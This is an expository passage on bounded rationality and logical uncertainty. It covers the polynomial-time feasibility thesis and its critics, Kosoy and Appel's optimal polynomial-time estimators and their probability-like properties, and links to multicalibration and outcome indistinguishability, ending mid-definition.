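Aaronson uses Cobham's rules to address the problem of logical omniscience. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591 on their own. Both tasks concern the same fact, so it is hard to say whether these people know it.

Aaronson argues that knowing a mathematical fact often amounts to knowing how to answer a family of questions in a reasonable time. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps by the school method, while the number of steps in the fastest known factoring method grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n. A person can therefore know how to multiply without knowing how to factor. Even if we close this person's abilities under Cobham's rules, so that they can do anything that combines what they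 can already do, they still cannot compute everything.

He explains the escape with a counting argument. There are uncountably many functions on the whole numbers, and a finite set of rules can generate only countably many of them. But the computable functions are also countable, and a reasoner that could compute all of them would still be far too powerful. The restrictions on length and on rounds exclude the functions that are computable but hopelessly slow.

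The same idea explains what mathematicians mean by a "known" prime. In 2011 the largest was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. "The next prime after that" also describes exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, yet nobody would claim it as a new record. According to Aaronson, the difference is that a program can write out the digits of 2^k − 1 in time proportional to their number, while no one has proved that any program finds the next prime in polynomial time. A proof of Harald Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between primes would show that such a program exists, and the phrase would then describe a known prime.

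Aaronson himself raises some difficulties with this account. A single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard for most people if they treat it as a question about large numbers in general, and trivial if they notice that the number ends in 0. He suggests that what matters is whether someone has a fast method for some family and recognises that the question belongs to it. A reasoner may also have time to run an algorithm that nobody has thought of. In 2001 a polynomial-time test for primes existed in the mathematical sense, but no mathematician could have used it. The best estimator in the class may be equally unknown, so the class reflects which answers a reasoner has time to compute, but not the work of discovering how to compute them.

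### One program for every size

Kosoy and Appel's framework lets an estimator receive advice that depends on the size of the question. Ladha and colleagues argue that feasible computation must exclude such advice, so that one program handles inputs of every size.

Their argument considers a separate device for each input length and does not require that anyone be able to build the devices. For each length n, consider only the string of n ones. The device for that length can accept or reject the string, so every infinite sequence of yeses and noes corresponds to some family of devices. Georg Cantor proved that there are uncountably many such sequences, but there are only countably many programs, because each is a finite text. Some of these families therefore decide questions that no program can decide. Since a feasible problem must at least be computable, some problems that these families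 solve are not feasible.

For example, the device for length n could store one bit recording whether the nth program in some list ever halts. Turing proved that no program can work this out for every n, but each device only has to look up its own bit.

The argument works against unrestricted advice, but it doesn't address the main objection, which is that the time needed to produce the advice isn't counted. If we allowed only advice that some program could compute, the number of families would become countable, but computing the advice could still take longer than the age of the universe. Ladha and colleagues note that when a single polynomial-time program has to build the device for every length, the solvable problems are exactly those in P. Kosoy and Appel use advice to prove that some optimal estimators exist, but the thesis gives no reason to call those estimators feasible.

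### High degrees and large constants

In his 1993 note *Feasible Functions*, Yuri Gurevich rejected both halves of the thesis, arguing that a polynomial-time computation may be infeasible and that a feasible one may not run in polynomial time. Walter Dean's *Computational Complexity Theory and the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2019) also records doubts about whether feasibility matches polynomial time.

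Compare an algorithm that takes n^100 steps with one that takes 1.01^n. Only the first is polynomial.

| Size n | 1.01^n steps | n^100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1.1 | 10^100 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 10^300 |
| 100,000 | about 10^432 | 10^500 |
| 200,000 | about 10^864 | about 10^530 |

The polynomial algorithm becomes faster at an input size of about 117,300, where both algorithms need around 10^507 steps. A computer performing a billion steps a second could run the exponential algorithm on inputs of size 3,470 in less than twelve days, but it could not finish the polynomial one even at size 2, which takes 2^100 steps.

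Defenders reply that such algorithms are rare. Theorists have proved that for every k some problem in P requires at least n^k steps, but they construct these problems specifically to require that many. Ladha and colleagues argue that once a problem of real interest is shown to be in P, its exponent usually falls soon afterwards. Their main example is linear programming, which means maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints, such as a factory's profit given its stocks of materials. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 takes exponential time in the worst case. Leonid Khachiyan's polynomial-time method, published in 1980, took about n⁴L steps, where L is the length of the input in bits, and was too slow to be useful. Narendra Karmarkar reduced this to n^3.5 L in 1984, Pravin Vaidya to n^2.5 L by 1989, and the exponent of n is now about 2.38.

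The test for primes followed a similar course. Its inventors first proved a bound of roughly n^12 steps for n-digit numbers, and Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later found a version that takes about n^6. People who need large primes still generally use randomised tests, which are faster.

This record is impressive, but it may partly reflect researchers' choice of problems, since they may prefer those on which they expect progress. Aaronson treats the scarcity of algorithms with running times like n^10,000 as an empirical fact that still needs an explanation. Even an algorithm with a low exponent can be too slow. An n³ algorithm takes 10^18 steps on an input of size one million, which is more than thirty years at a billion steps a second.

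The reply also transfers poorly to estimators, because it concerns problems that someone has solved exactly. An optimal polynomial-time estimator has to do about as well as every polynomial-time rival, including those that take n^100 steps, and we have no history of estimators to suggest that such slow rivals are no more accurate. As with the predictors that never dominate their whole class, a better estimator may always be available at a higher exponent.

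### Worst cases and typical cases

The simplex method also casts doubt on the other half of the thesis. It takes exponential time in the worst case, yet people have used it successfully for decades. Edmonds wrote in 1965 that how good the method is was an outstanding open question. In 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained its success by showing that small random changes to the numbers in a problem make the expected running time polynomial. Programs for satisfiability likewise solve many large practical instances, even though the problem is NP-complete.

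Aaronson replies that complexity theory has studied average cases as well as worst cases since the 1980s. Most theorists believe that some NP problems are hard on average, and modern cryptography depends on this being true. For a few problems, such as computing discrete logarithms, a random instance is known to be as hard as the hardest one.

This objection is easier to answer for estimators, because they may be wrong occasionally. Suppose a method gives the right answer within n³ steps on 99% of the questions and takes exponentially long on the rest. If we stop it after n³ steps and return a probability of 1/2 whenever it hasn't finished, we get an estimator that always runs in polynomial time. Its Brier score is 1% of 1/4, or 0.0025. A method that is usually fast can therefore become a polynomial-time estimator with little loss of accuracy. We still have to say which questions are typical,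 and as Aaronson notes, it is hard to specify a distribution that matches the instances people meet in practice.

### Coins and quantum computers

It isn't obvious whether P should still be the standard for a person who can use randomised algorithms by tossing a coin. The class BPP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with random bits can answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as desired.

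Most theorists now think that BPP equals P. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that the two are equal if, as is widely believed, some problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits. But nobody has proved the equality unconditionally. Ladha and colleagues argue from this that no one will soon derive the thesis from the concept of feasibility alone. A precise argument that feasible computation is exactly P would have to determine whether allowing random coin flips makes more problems feasible, and so would settle whether P equals BPP. They doubt that conceptual analysis can settle a question that mathematicians have been unable to answer for decades.

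Quantum computers pose a bigger challenge. Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, which no known method achieves on an ordinary computer. A reasoner with a large, reliable quantum computer would therefore have no reason to be unsure whether the smallest prime factor of a big number ends in 1. Leonid Levin and Gil Kalai doubt that anyone can build such a machine, and Kalai takes this to support the usual view of which machines are reasonable. Aaronson considers it a virtue of the polynomial–exponential distinction that it is sensitive to a change as large as the move to quantum physics but not to the number of tapes on a Turing machine.

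The simplest approach for a theory of bounded belief is to state which kind of machine the reasoner has. The polynomial-time classes for randomised and quantum computers are also closed under calling subroutines, so the theory keeps its main conveniences whichever class it uses. There is then a separate thesis for each kind of machine, and which one applies is a question of physics.

### One agent with a fixed budget

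Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take about 10^60 steps. Because the board's size is fixed, that number is a constant, and so counts as polynomial. The thesis therefore doesn't explain why a person who knows the rules can't play perfectly. Aaronson raises this objection and gives what he calls the usual response, that absurdly large constants are rare enough for growth rates to have explanatory force until someone shows otherwise. He can add that chess on an n × n board provably takes more than polynomial time. The usual response is a reasonable rule of thumb, but ordinary chess is an exception because its constant is absurdly large.

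Choosing a different growth rate would not fix this. The philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out that if a given number of steps is feasible, one more seems feasible too, yet not every number of steps is feasible. Any sharp line between feasible and infeasible numbers therefore looks arbitrary. Complexity theorists avoid drawing one by classifying how running times grow rather than individual numbers of steps, so an agent can't learn from their classes whether its own computing budget is enough to answer a particular question.

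### When only part of the problem is large

Cognitive scientists have argued over the thesis because they need to know which problems a mind could plausibly solve. Marcello Frixione, among others, held that a theory of a mental ability should not require people to solve intractable problems, and many researchers took "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij agrees that minds are limited to tractable problems but argues that polynomial time is too strict a limit and could lead psychologists to reject correct theories. She proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead.

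A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, k measures some other feature of the input, c is a constant, and f may grow arbitrarily fast. The running time can be exponential in k but must be polynomial in n.

Suppose a school wants to hold all its exams at the same hour and is willing to cancel at most k of them so that no student has two at once. When k can be large, this problem is NP-complete. The school can search for a solution by picking any two exams that clash, one of which it must cancel, and trying each cancellation in turn. In each case it then looks for another clash and repeats the process, stopping after k cancellations. With 1,000 exams and k = 10, this produces at most 1,024 lines of search, each requiring little more than repeated passes through the list of clashes. Checking every possible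 set of ten exams would mean looking at about 2.6 × 10^23 sets.

If k never exceeds ten, checking every set also takes polynomial time, with an exponent of about ten. Both methods are then in polynomial time, but van Rooij's criterion distinguishes them. It is therefore a better test than polynomial time, both for methods with high exponents and for problems that are hard only in unusual cases.

The same idea applies to degrees of belief. Computing exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general, but the number of steps the standard exact method takes grows roughly as n × 2^w for n yes-or-no variables, where w, the treewidth, measures how tangled the network's connections are. With thirty variables and a treewidth of five, that is about a thousand steps instead of a billion. A person whose beliefs form a large but loosely connected network could therefore keep them coherent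 with a modest amount of computation.

This is more informative than saying that coherence is infeasible, but it needs evidence that k is small in the situations people face. Almost any problem becomes tractable if the theorist can choose the parameter freely, since the size of the input could serve as k. The function f may also be enormous. The proposal is testable, though, because it predicts that people should cope with larger problems as long as k stays small and do badly when k grows.

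### What the bound can justify

To prove that one estimator is better than all others of its kind, a theorist needs a class of estimators that doesn't depend on the machine and that still contains estimators after they are combined or corrected. Polynomial time is the smallest such class that includes quadratic time, so there are good reasons to optimise over it.

The arguments for using polynomial time as the bound don't show that a given agent has time to run every algorithm in the class. For long enough numbers, the best polynomial-time estimator for the licence plate bet tests for primality and always assigns a probability of 0 or 1. To explain why a pedestrian doing mental arithmetic should say 23.7%, we have to count how many divisions the pedestrian has time for.

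## Optimal polynomial-time estimators and how far they behave like probabilities

Kosoy and Appel open with the question of whether the number on a licence plate is prime. As they acknowledge, this example cannot illustrate what a polynomial-time reasoner should believe about a question it has no time to settle, because polynomial time is enough to test long numbers for primality. They suggest the example would suit a tighter bound, such as the class NC, which contains the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. For polynomial time, they use an example from cryptography.

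A one-way function g is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A program can compute g(x) from x in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time program given g(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Negligible means that the chance shrinks faster than 1/k^d for every fixed d, where k is the number of bits in x. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. The example needs g to be one-to-one as well, so that no two inputs give the same output. One candidate raises a suitably chosen number to the power x and takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

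A reasoner is given g(x) and y, where x and y are random strings of k bits each, and has to estimate a bit b. This bit is 1 if the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For example, if x is 1011 and y is 0110, they share a 1 only in the third place, so b = 1. Since g is one-to-one, g(x) and y determine b. A reasoner with unlimited time could try all 2^k strings, find x, and reach a Brier score of 0.

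Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that if g is one-way, no polynomial-time program can guess b with a success rate more than negligibly above 1/2. Cryptographers call such a bit a hard-core bit. Kosoy and Appel deduce that the best polynomial-time estimate is 1/2 on every question, with a Brier score of 1/4. Suppose an estimator scored 1/4 − δ, with δ > 0. A guesser could run it and guess 1 with the probability it returned. The guesser's chance of being wrong would be the average distance between the estimate and b. This is at most the square root of the average squared distance, √(1/4 − δ), which is at most 1/2 − δ. The guesser would therefore be right with probability at least 1/2 + δ, so by Goldreich and Levin's theorem δ must be negligible.

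The uncertainty depends on how the question is presented. A reasoner who receives x instead of g(x) can work out b by comparing the two strings place by place. The answers are the same and equally frequent, but the best score is now 0.

### What makes an estimator optimal

In the June 2019 version of their paper, Kosoy and Appel define a distributional estimation problem as a pair (D, f). D is a family of probability distributions over questions, one for each size k, and f gives each question's correct answer as a number within fixed limits. For yes-or-no questions, f is 1 or 0. f can also be a quantity, such as the fraction of a number's prime factors that end in 1, in which case the estimate acts as an expected value instead of a probability.

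A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal for (D, f) if, for every polynomial-time estimator Q, there is an asymptotically small ε such that

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k).

E is the average over questions of size k and over any random bits the estimators use. P and Q must respect the same limits on random bits and advice. The theorist decides in advance which functions ε count as small, subject to a few rules. For example, the sum of two small functions must be small, and so must any function below a small one. The negligible functions are one choice.

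Without ε, even the hard-core bit would have no optimal estimator. A rival to the constant 1/2 could try k³ random strings, compute g for each, and give the exact answer whenever one matched. For k = 100 this improves the Brier score by about 2 × 10^−25, and a rival that tried k⁴ strings would do better still. These gains are all negligible, so they fall within the ε that the definition allows. But ε can differ for each rival, so an optimal estimator may do much worse than a particular rival until the questions become very long.

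Expected squared error is lowest when the estimate is the true average of a quantity or the true frequency of a yes-or-no answer. Kosoy and Appel's claim that squared error is the only scoring rule with this property for arbitrary expected values is too strong as stated, because a penalty of e^f − e^p − e^p(f − p) for stating p when the answer is f is also lowest on average when p is the true average. A better reason for choosing squared error is that it makes the error behave like a distance, which the proofs below rely on.

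A disadvantage of using squared error is that an optimal estimator can give probability 0 to a claim that turns out to be true. This can happen because the error for such a mistake is only 1 and the mistake may be rare. A logarithmic score would make the penalty infinite. Kosoy and Appel mention this alternative but set it aside because it creates other difficulties.

### An adversary who sees the estimate

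In the finite model with numbers from 1 to 30, the errors of the best estimate added up to zero within each class. For polynomial time, Kosoy and Appel replace the classes with an adversary S. It takes the question x and the estimate P(x) and returns a number between fixed limits, positive to bet that the estimate is too high and negative to bet that it is too low. Their second definition requires E[(P − f)S] to be asymptotically small for every polynomial-time S, so no such adversary can predict the direction of P's errors well enough to profit from its bets.

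This condition is called orthogonality because, in the geometry of squared error, two functions are at right angles when the average of their product is zero. Orthogonality is nearly equivalent to optimality.

To see why an optimal estimator is orthogonal, suppose an adversary with outputs between −1 and 1 achieves E[(P − f)S] = c. Subtracting a multiple of the adversary's output from P gives a new polynomial-time estimator, P − tS, with error

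E[(P − tS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2tc + t²E[S²].

Setting t = c lowers the error by at least c². If P is optimal, no rival can lower the error by more than ε, so the correlation c is at most √ε. The square root weakens the guarantee. Even if no rival can improve the Brier score by more than 10^−6, an adversary may still achieve a correlation of 10^−3.

The new estimator also needs a little advice, because the sign and magnitude of the best t may change from one size to the next, perhaps in ways that no fast program can compute. But t only has to be roughly right, so the advice can consist of a sign and the exponent of a power of two. The number of bits this takes grows no faster than the logarithm of k.

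The converse holds without advice and with no loss in the error bound. As in the finite model, the error of a rival Q is P's error plus the average squared difference between P and Q, plus 2E[(P − f)(Q − P)]. This last term was exactly zero in the finite model, but here it is only small, because a polynomial-time adversary can compute Q − P. Q therefore cannot beat P by more than a small amount.

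The best estimator limited to one division could still have a detectable bias, because correcting it took a second division. When the limit is polynomial time, P − tS can always be computed within it, so a rival estimator can remove any bias that an adversary can find.

### Calibration within recognisable groups

An optimal estimator is calibrated for much the same reason. If P returns values between 0.7 and 0.8 on a fraction α of all questions, and these values are too high by an average of d, then subtracting d from them lowers the overall error by αd². No competing estimator can lower the error by more than ε, so d is at most √(ε/α). The fraction of true answers to these questions therefore lies between 0.7 and 0.8, give or take √(ε/α).

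With ε = 10^−6, this margin is 0.3 percentage points for a group that contains a tenth of the questions. For a group that contains one question in 10,000 it is ten points, and for one that contains one in a million it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Kosoy and Appel also require enough advice to store d to a suitable accuracy.

The argument still works if the group depends on the question as well as on the estimate. P must be calibrated on any group that a polynomial-time program can pick out, such as questions whose y begins with 1, provided the group is not too rare. This is far more demanding than ordinary calibration. The forecaster who always gave rain a 50% chance would fail, because the odd days are easy to pick out.

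Kosoy and Appel derive calibration from a more general theorem about changing the distribution of questions. If a polynomial-time program assigns each question a weight, P remains optimal under the new weights, although the allowance ε grows as the average weight falls. The distribution D therefore does not have to be exactly right, as long as a polynomial-time program could compute the correction.

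### Adding and dividing estimates

The hard-core bit can also show how estimates combine. Let c now be the first bit of y, which the reasoner can simply read.

| Claim | Best polynomial-time estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| c = 1 | c | 0 |
| b = 1 and c = 1 | c/2 | 0.125 |
| b = 1 and c = 0 | (1 − c)/2 | 0.125 |
| b and c differ | 1/2 | 0.25 |

The claims "b = 1 and c = 1" and "b = 1 and c = 0" exclude each other and together cover every case in which b = 1. Their estimates, c/2 and (1 − c)/2, add up to 1/2, the estimate for b = 1, as probabilities should. If P₁ and P₂ are orthogonal estimators for two claims that exclude each other, then P₁ + P₂ is an orthogonal estimator for the claim that one of them is true. Its error is the sum of the two errors, and since an adversary can't predict either error, it can't predict their sum. The same proof covers weighted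 sums, so expected values also add up in the usual way. If the estimators are only known to be optimal, one must first convert them to orthogonal ones, with the square root and the advice described above.

Additivity takes little computation for Kosoy and Appel's estimators, even though checking coherence is NP-complete, because their estimates add up correctly only on average and only up to a small error. These errors can accumulate, so adding a thousand estimates may make the guarantee a thousand times weaker.

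Conditional probabilities work by division, as in ordinary probability theory. To estimate L given M, Kosoy and Appel look for an optimal estimator on only the questions for which M is true. They prove that dividing an orthogonal estimate of "L and M" by an orthogonal estimate of M produces such an estimator. In the table, the estimate for "c = 1" given that b = 1 is c/2 divided by 1/2, which is c.

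Dividing an estimate of "L and M" by an estimate of M gives an estimate of L given M, provided M is not too rare. The allowance for error is ε divided by the fraction of questions for which M is true, so if M is true for one question in a hundred, the allowance is 100ε. The quotient also has to be adjusted if it exceeds 1 or the estimate of M is zero, which can happen when the estimates are slightly inaccurate. Conversely, multiplying an estimate of M by an estimate of L given M gives an estimate of "L and M".

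### When probabilities multiply

The probability that two independent events both occur is the product of their probabilities. The counterpart of this rule for optimal polynomial-time estimators has the most demanding condition in the theory. Kosoy and Appel describe a situation in which learning the answer to one question could not help a polynomial-time reasoner with the other. They do not try to define independence in general.

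Suppose the first answer depends on only one part of the question, and a polynomial-time program, given that part, can generate random versions of the rest together with correct answers to the second question. A reasoner could then produce as many examples of the second question and its answer as it liked, so being told one more answer would not help with the first question. The product of orthogonal estimators for the two answers is then an orthogonal estimator for the claim that both answers are yes.

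Two hard-core bits from separately drawn strings meet the conditions. The program can choose x₂ and y₂ itself, then compute g(x₂) and the second bit from them, so it never has to invert g. The best estimate of the probability that both bits are 1 is therefore 1/4. Kosoy and Appel compare such a program to an examiner who can write questions with known answers, even though the candidate, and perhaps the examiner, could not solve them from scratch.

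Statistical independence is not enough to justify multiplying two estimates. Take the claims "b = 1" and "b and c differ". Each is true for almost exactly half of all questions, and both are true for almost exactly a quarter, so they count as statistically independent. The best estimate for each is 1/2, but the product, 1/4, is a poor estimate that both are true. Both are true exactly when b = 1 and c = 0, and the reasoner can read c, so it should estimate 1/2 when c is 0 and 0 when c is 1. This gives a Brier score of 0.125, against 0.1875 for always estimating 1/4. Kosoy and Appel's conditions exclude this case because b depends on the whole question, leaving no part of the question to generate at random.

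### Whether the estimate is unique

Any two optimal estimators P and Q must agree closely on average. If they gave very different answers to the same question, it would be hard to call either answer the probability. They must agree because the estimator (P + Q)/2 also takes polynomial time, and its mean squared error is the average of the errors of P and Q, minus a quarter of E[(P − Q)²]. If P and Q differed by 0.2 on every question, the error of (P + Q)/2 would be 0.01 below the average of their errors, so P and Q could not both be optimal. Kosoy and Appel prove the result for orthogonal estimators by using the difference P − Q as the adversary against both. Their theorem assumes that nearly all questions have at most polynomial length.

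Two optimal estimators can still disagree completely about one question, such as whether b = 1 for a particular g(x) and y, because changing a single answer hardly affects the average. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which partly funded the work, describes these probabilities as dependent on context. Someone who wants the probability of a single claim must first choose a family of questions that includes it, and the theory doesn't specify which family to choose.

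### Supposing something false

If b is 0, supposing that b = 1 contradicts arithmetic, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Conditional estimates seem to have the same problem. An estimator for L given M only has to be accurate on the questions for which M is true, so it could apparently return anything on the others.

Kosoy and Appel prove that it can't do so if the falsity of M is hard to detect. Suppose P and Q are both orthogonal estimators for the same claim, given that b = 1. By uniqueness, they agree closely on questions for which b is 1. If they disagreed more on questions for which b is 0, a polynomial-time program could compute the size of their disagreement and use it to predict b. Since no such program can predict b, the two estimators must agree on those questions too.

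When b and c are both 0 for a question, we can still ask whether they would differ if b were 1. The conditional estimate is 1 − c, which is 1. Most people would give the same answer, although b and c do not in fact differ and b could not have been 1.

The theorem requires an orthogonal estimator for M whose output never falls below some positive level. The allowed disagreement is then ε divided by that level. For the hard-core bit, the level is 1/2, so the allowed disagreement is 2ε. The theorem doesn't cover what would follow if a given composite number were prime, because a polynomial-time test assigns that supposition probability 0. As MIRI explains, a reasoner can condition on a false statement only while it lacks the resources to discover that the statement is false.

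Kosoy and Appel hope that this will help with paradoxes in decision theory where an agent has to consider what would happen if it did something it can prove it will not do. This account of such suppositions is limited, though, because the estimate reflects what is true of similar-looking questions for which the supposition holds. An agent that learns more may find that those questions no longer look similar, and it would then have no answer.

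### Which assumptions matter most

The proofs all combine the estimators into a new estimator or a new adversary, which works because P has to withstand every polynomial-time program, including programs that run P and then continue for much longer. The proofs rely mainly on this requirement, which also makes optimal estimators hard to find. Given such an estimator, additivity and uniqueness need little else. Calibration and division also need the groups or conditions to be common enough, and many interesting conditions are rare. Multiplication needs a way to generate solved examples, and nobody has one for many mathematical questions.

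None of the general theorems assumes that one-way functions exist. If they did not exist, however, the hard-core bit would no longer be uncertain, and the example would no longer show that an optimal estimator can differ from an exact solution.

### Random sequences and entropy

Other theorists had already described facts that are settled but look random to an observer with limited time. Jack Lutz's *Resource-Bounded Measure* (1998) does this with betting strategies. A gambler bets at fair odds on each bit of an infinite sequence in turn, using a polynomial-time program to choose each stake. The sequence looks random to polynomial-time observers if no such gambler's winnings grow without limit. This test classifies an entire sequence, whereas an estimator returns a number for each question. Kosoy and Appel think the two ideas are closely related but leave a formal comparison to future work.

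Computational versions of entropy are a closer analogue. Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an ideal observer is. Since g(x) and y determine the hard-core bit, its Shannon entropy given them is zero. But to an observer limited to polynomial time, the bit is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so it has about one bit of entropy. *Computational Analogues of Entropy* (Boaz Barak, Ronen Shaltiel and Avi Wigderson, 2003) studies several definitions that capture this difference.

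A recent definition of time-bounded entropy takes the minimum over probability models that run within a time limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies it to secure pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that no fast program can distinguish from a random string. If a generator turns 128 random bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits for polynomial-time observers. The paper also defines a conditional version for cases such as image classification, where only the label needs predicting. Estimators have the same task, but with the Brier score in place of entropy. Entropy is a single number for a whole distribution, so it measures the remaining uncertainty without giving the probability to assign to each question.

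### Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration

Orthogonality also appears in research on predictions about people. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what it could mean for a patient to have a 70% chance of surviving for five years, when that patient will either survive or not. They propose a test that replaces each real outcome in the patients' records with the toss of a coin weighted by the predicted probability. The predictor passes if no program in a chosen class can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones with an advantage of more than ε.

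In an example much like the hard-core bit, half of the people are certain to have one outcome and half are certain to have the other, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. The best feasible prediction is then 1/2 for everyone.

A short calculation connects this test to Kosoy and Appel's adversary. Let A(x, o) be 1 if the testing program accepts question x with outcome o, and 0 if it does not. The difference between its acceptance rates on real and invented outcomes is

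E[(f − P) × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))].

The second factor is a number that an adversary could return, so a program that tells the outcomes apart also predicts the direction of P's errors. Conversely, any adversary can be turned into a testing program with half the advantage. The two conditions are therefore equivalent up to a factor of two when the testing program is also given the prediction for each sampled person.

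Dwork and colleagues prove that this form of their test is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in some collection, such as patients over sixty or patients with a certain gene. Algorithmic fairness researchers introduced the idea to prevent a predictor from being accurate overall but wrong about particular groups. Kosoy and Appel's calibration theorem shows that optimal polynomial-time estimators meet much the same condition for groups that a polynomial-time program can recognise.

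Multicalibration also shows that the hard-core bit is less of a special case than it looks. Russell Impagliazzo proved a lemma in 1995 that if a yes-or-no function is somewhat hard for fast programs to compute on average, there is a large set of inputs on which those programs can't distinguish its values from coin tosses. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) strengthens the lemma by dividing the inputs into pieces and finding such a set within each piece, and *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends the lemma to functions whose values are probabilities.

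Such a set can be built from a group of claims that all have a best estimate of 24%. It contains all the true claims and an equal number of false ones chosen at random, so it makes up 48% of the group. Half the claims in the set are true, but no fast program can identify which half, since otherwise it could have improved on 24%. The program can't identify the set either, so it can't use 1/2 as its estimate there and something lower elsewhere.

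### Whether the predictor must be larger than its critics

Dwork and colleagues choose the testing programs first and then build a predictor that passes their tests. If the tests are circuits with s elementary components, each handling inputs of one length, a predictor of size about s/ε² is enough, however complicated the real outcomes are. The method starts with any predictor, looks for a test it fails, corrects the predictor as in P − tS, and repeats. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least about ε². For yes-or-no outcomes, a starting predictor that always gives 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4, so with ε = 0.1 the process can stop after at most 25 corrections.

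The finished predictor contains the tests it failed during construction, so it is generally larger than any of them. A larger test may still detect a pattern in its errors. An optimal polynomial-time estimator must meet a stronger requirement because a single program must pass tests with any polynomial running time.

A predictor can be smaller than the circuits it fools. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that for every yes-or-no function of n bits, there is a size s, which depends on the function, such that some predictor of size at most s fools all circuits of size up to s^100, with an advantage of at most 1/10. According to *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), at least three arguments in earlier work had suggested that a predictor always has to be larger than the circuits it fools. Those arguments don't apply here because they depend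 on choosing a difficult function after fixing the predictor's size.

Such a size exists because the squared error can fall by a fixed amount only so many times before it reaches zero. If going from size s to size s^100 allowed a large improvement, one could move to the larger size and repeat the comparison, but eventually the improvement would have to be small. Dwork and Tankala report a similar result for neural networks. The network with the lowest squared error among those of a given size is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. So even under an exact limit, the kind of bias that affected the estimator with one division is unusual in this setting. The guarantee is weak in other ways, since s may be as large as n to the power 10^300 and an advantage of 1/10 is far from negligible.

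Kosoy and Appel's adversaries can also run P on questions other than the one being tested, if they have enough time and advice. Dwork and colleagues study tests that can query the predictor in this way, and find that satisfying them takes much more computation. They prove that if some problems solvable with polynomial memory cannot be solved in randomised polynomial time, then for some distributions no polynomial-time predictor can pass a certain collection of fast tests of this kind once the permitted advantage shrinks with the size of the question. So for some problems, whether an optimal estimator exists may depend on how small an error must be to be ignored and how much advice the estimator may use.

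## When optimal estimators exist and what they cost to run

Proving that an estimator is optimal requires proving that no other polynomial-time program does noticeably better. Theorists can rarely prove this kind of hardness without assuming something, and for the hard-core bit they assume that one-way functions exist. A reader commenting on *A complexity theoretic approach to logical uncertainty (draft)*, an early version of the theory, worried that perhaps no interesting problem has an optimal estimator, and asked whether one was known for anything like computing the digits of π.

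Whether an optimal estimator exists depends partly on how small a rival's advantage must be before we ignore it. *Quasi-optimal predictors* compares a stricter standard, under which the advantage must be negligible, with a looser one, under which it only has to tend to zero as the questions get longer. The post describes a problem, built from a one-way function, that has an optimal predictor under the looser standard but not under the stricter one.

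Kosoy and Appel prove their general existence theorems using a third standard of optimality, which they chose so that the best program of limited length automatically meets it. To state this standard, they have to separate the computing budget from the size of the question.

### A separate parameter for the budget

Kosoy introduced this separation in the 2015 post *Optimal predictor schemes*. J is now the size of the question, and k is the computing budget. An estimator gives one estimate for each budget, and its running time must stay below some polynomial in J and k.

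Suppose the pedestrian may divide the number on the plate by every prime up to k. If we treat divisibility by different primes as independent, a number with none of these primes as a factor has a 28% chance of being prime when k is 10 and a 52% chance when k is 100. The average Brier score over all numbers of about that size is 0.046 when k is 10 and 0.030 when k is 100. Raising k to 10,000 lowers the score to zero, because every seven-digit composite has a prime factor below 3,163.

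Let ζ(k) be the lowest score that any program can reach with budget k on questions of a given size. The best estimator at budget k scores ζ(k), but a competing polynomial-time program may take k² steps and score as low as ζ(k²). No estimator limited to k steps can match such a program at every budget. However, always answering 1/2 scores 1/4, so ζ starts at 1/4 or less, and it never increases as k grows or goes below zero. If we keep squaring the budget, the reductions in ζ add up to at most 1/4, so at most 25 squarings can each lower the score by 0.01 or more.

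| Budget k | log k | log log k |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 256 | 8 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 4 |
| about 4.3 billion | 32 | 5 |
| about 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 | 6 |

The budget k in each row of the table is the square of the one above it. Logarithms here are base 2, so squaring k doubles log k and adds 1 to log log k. Raising k to any other fixed power also adds a constant to log log k, which is about 1.58 for cubing.

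A reasoner deciding how much to compute therefore gains little from polynomially more computation at most scales, though it may gain a lot at a few. This guarantee is of little practical use. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need more than 580 years to use up the budget in the last row, so every budget a person is likely to have falls within the first few rows, and the score could drop sharply at each of those without contradicting the argument.

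### Which errors count as small

Let ε(J, k) be the amount by which a rival beats the estimator on questions of size J with budget k. Kosoy and Appel count ε as small if there are a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every J,

ε(J, 2)/(2 log 2) + ε(J, 3)/(3 log 3) + ε(J, 4)/(4 log 4) + … ≤ M log log p(J).

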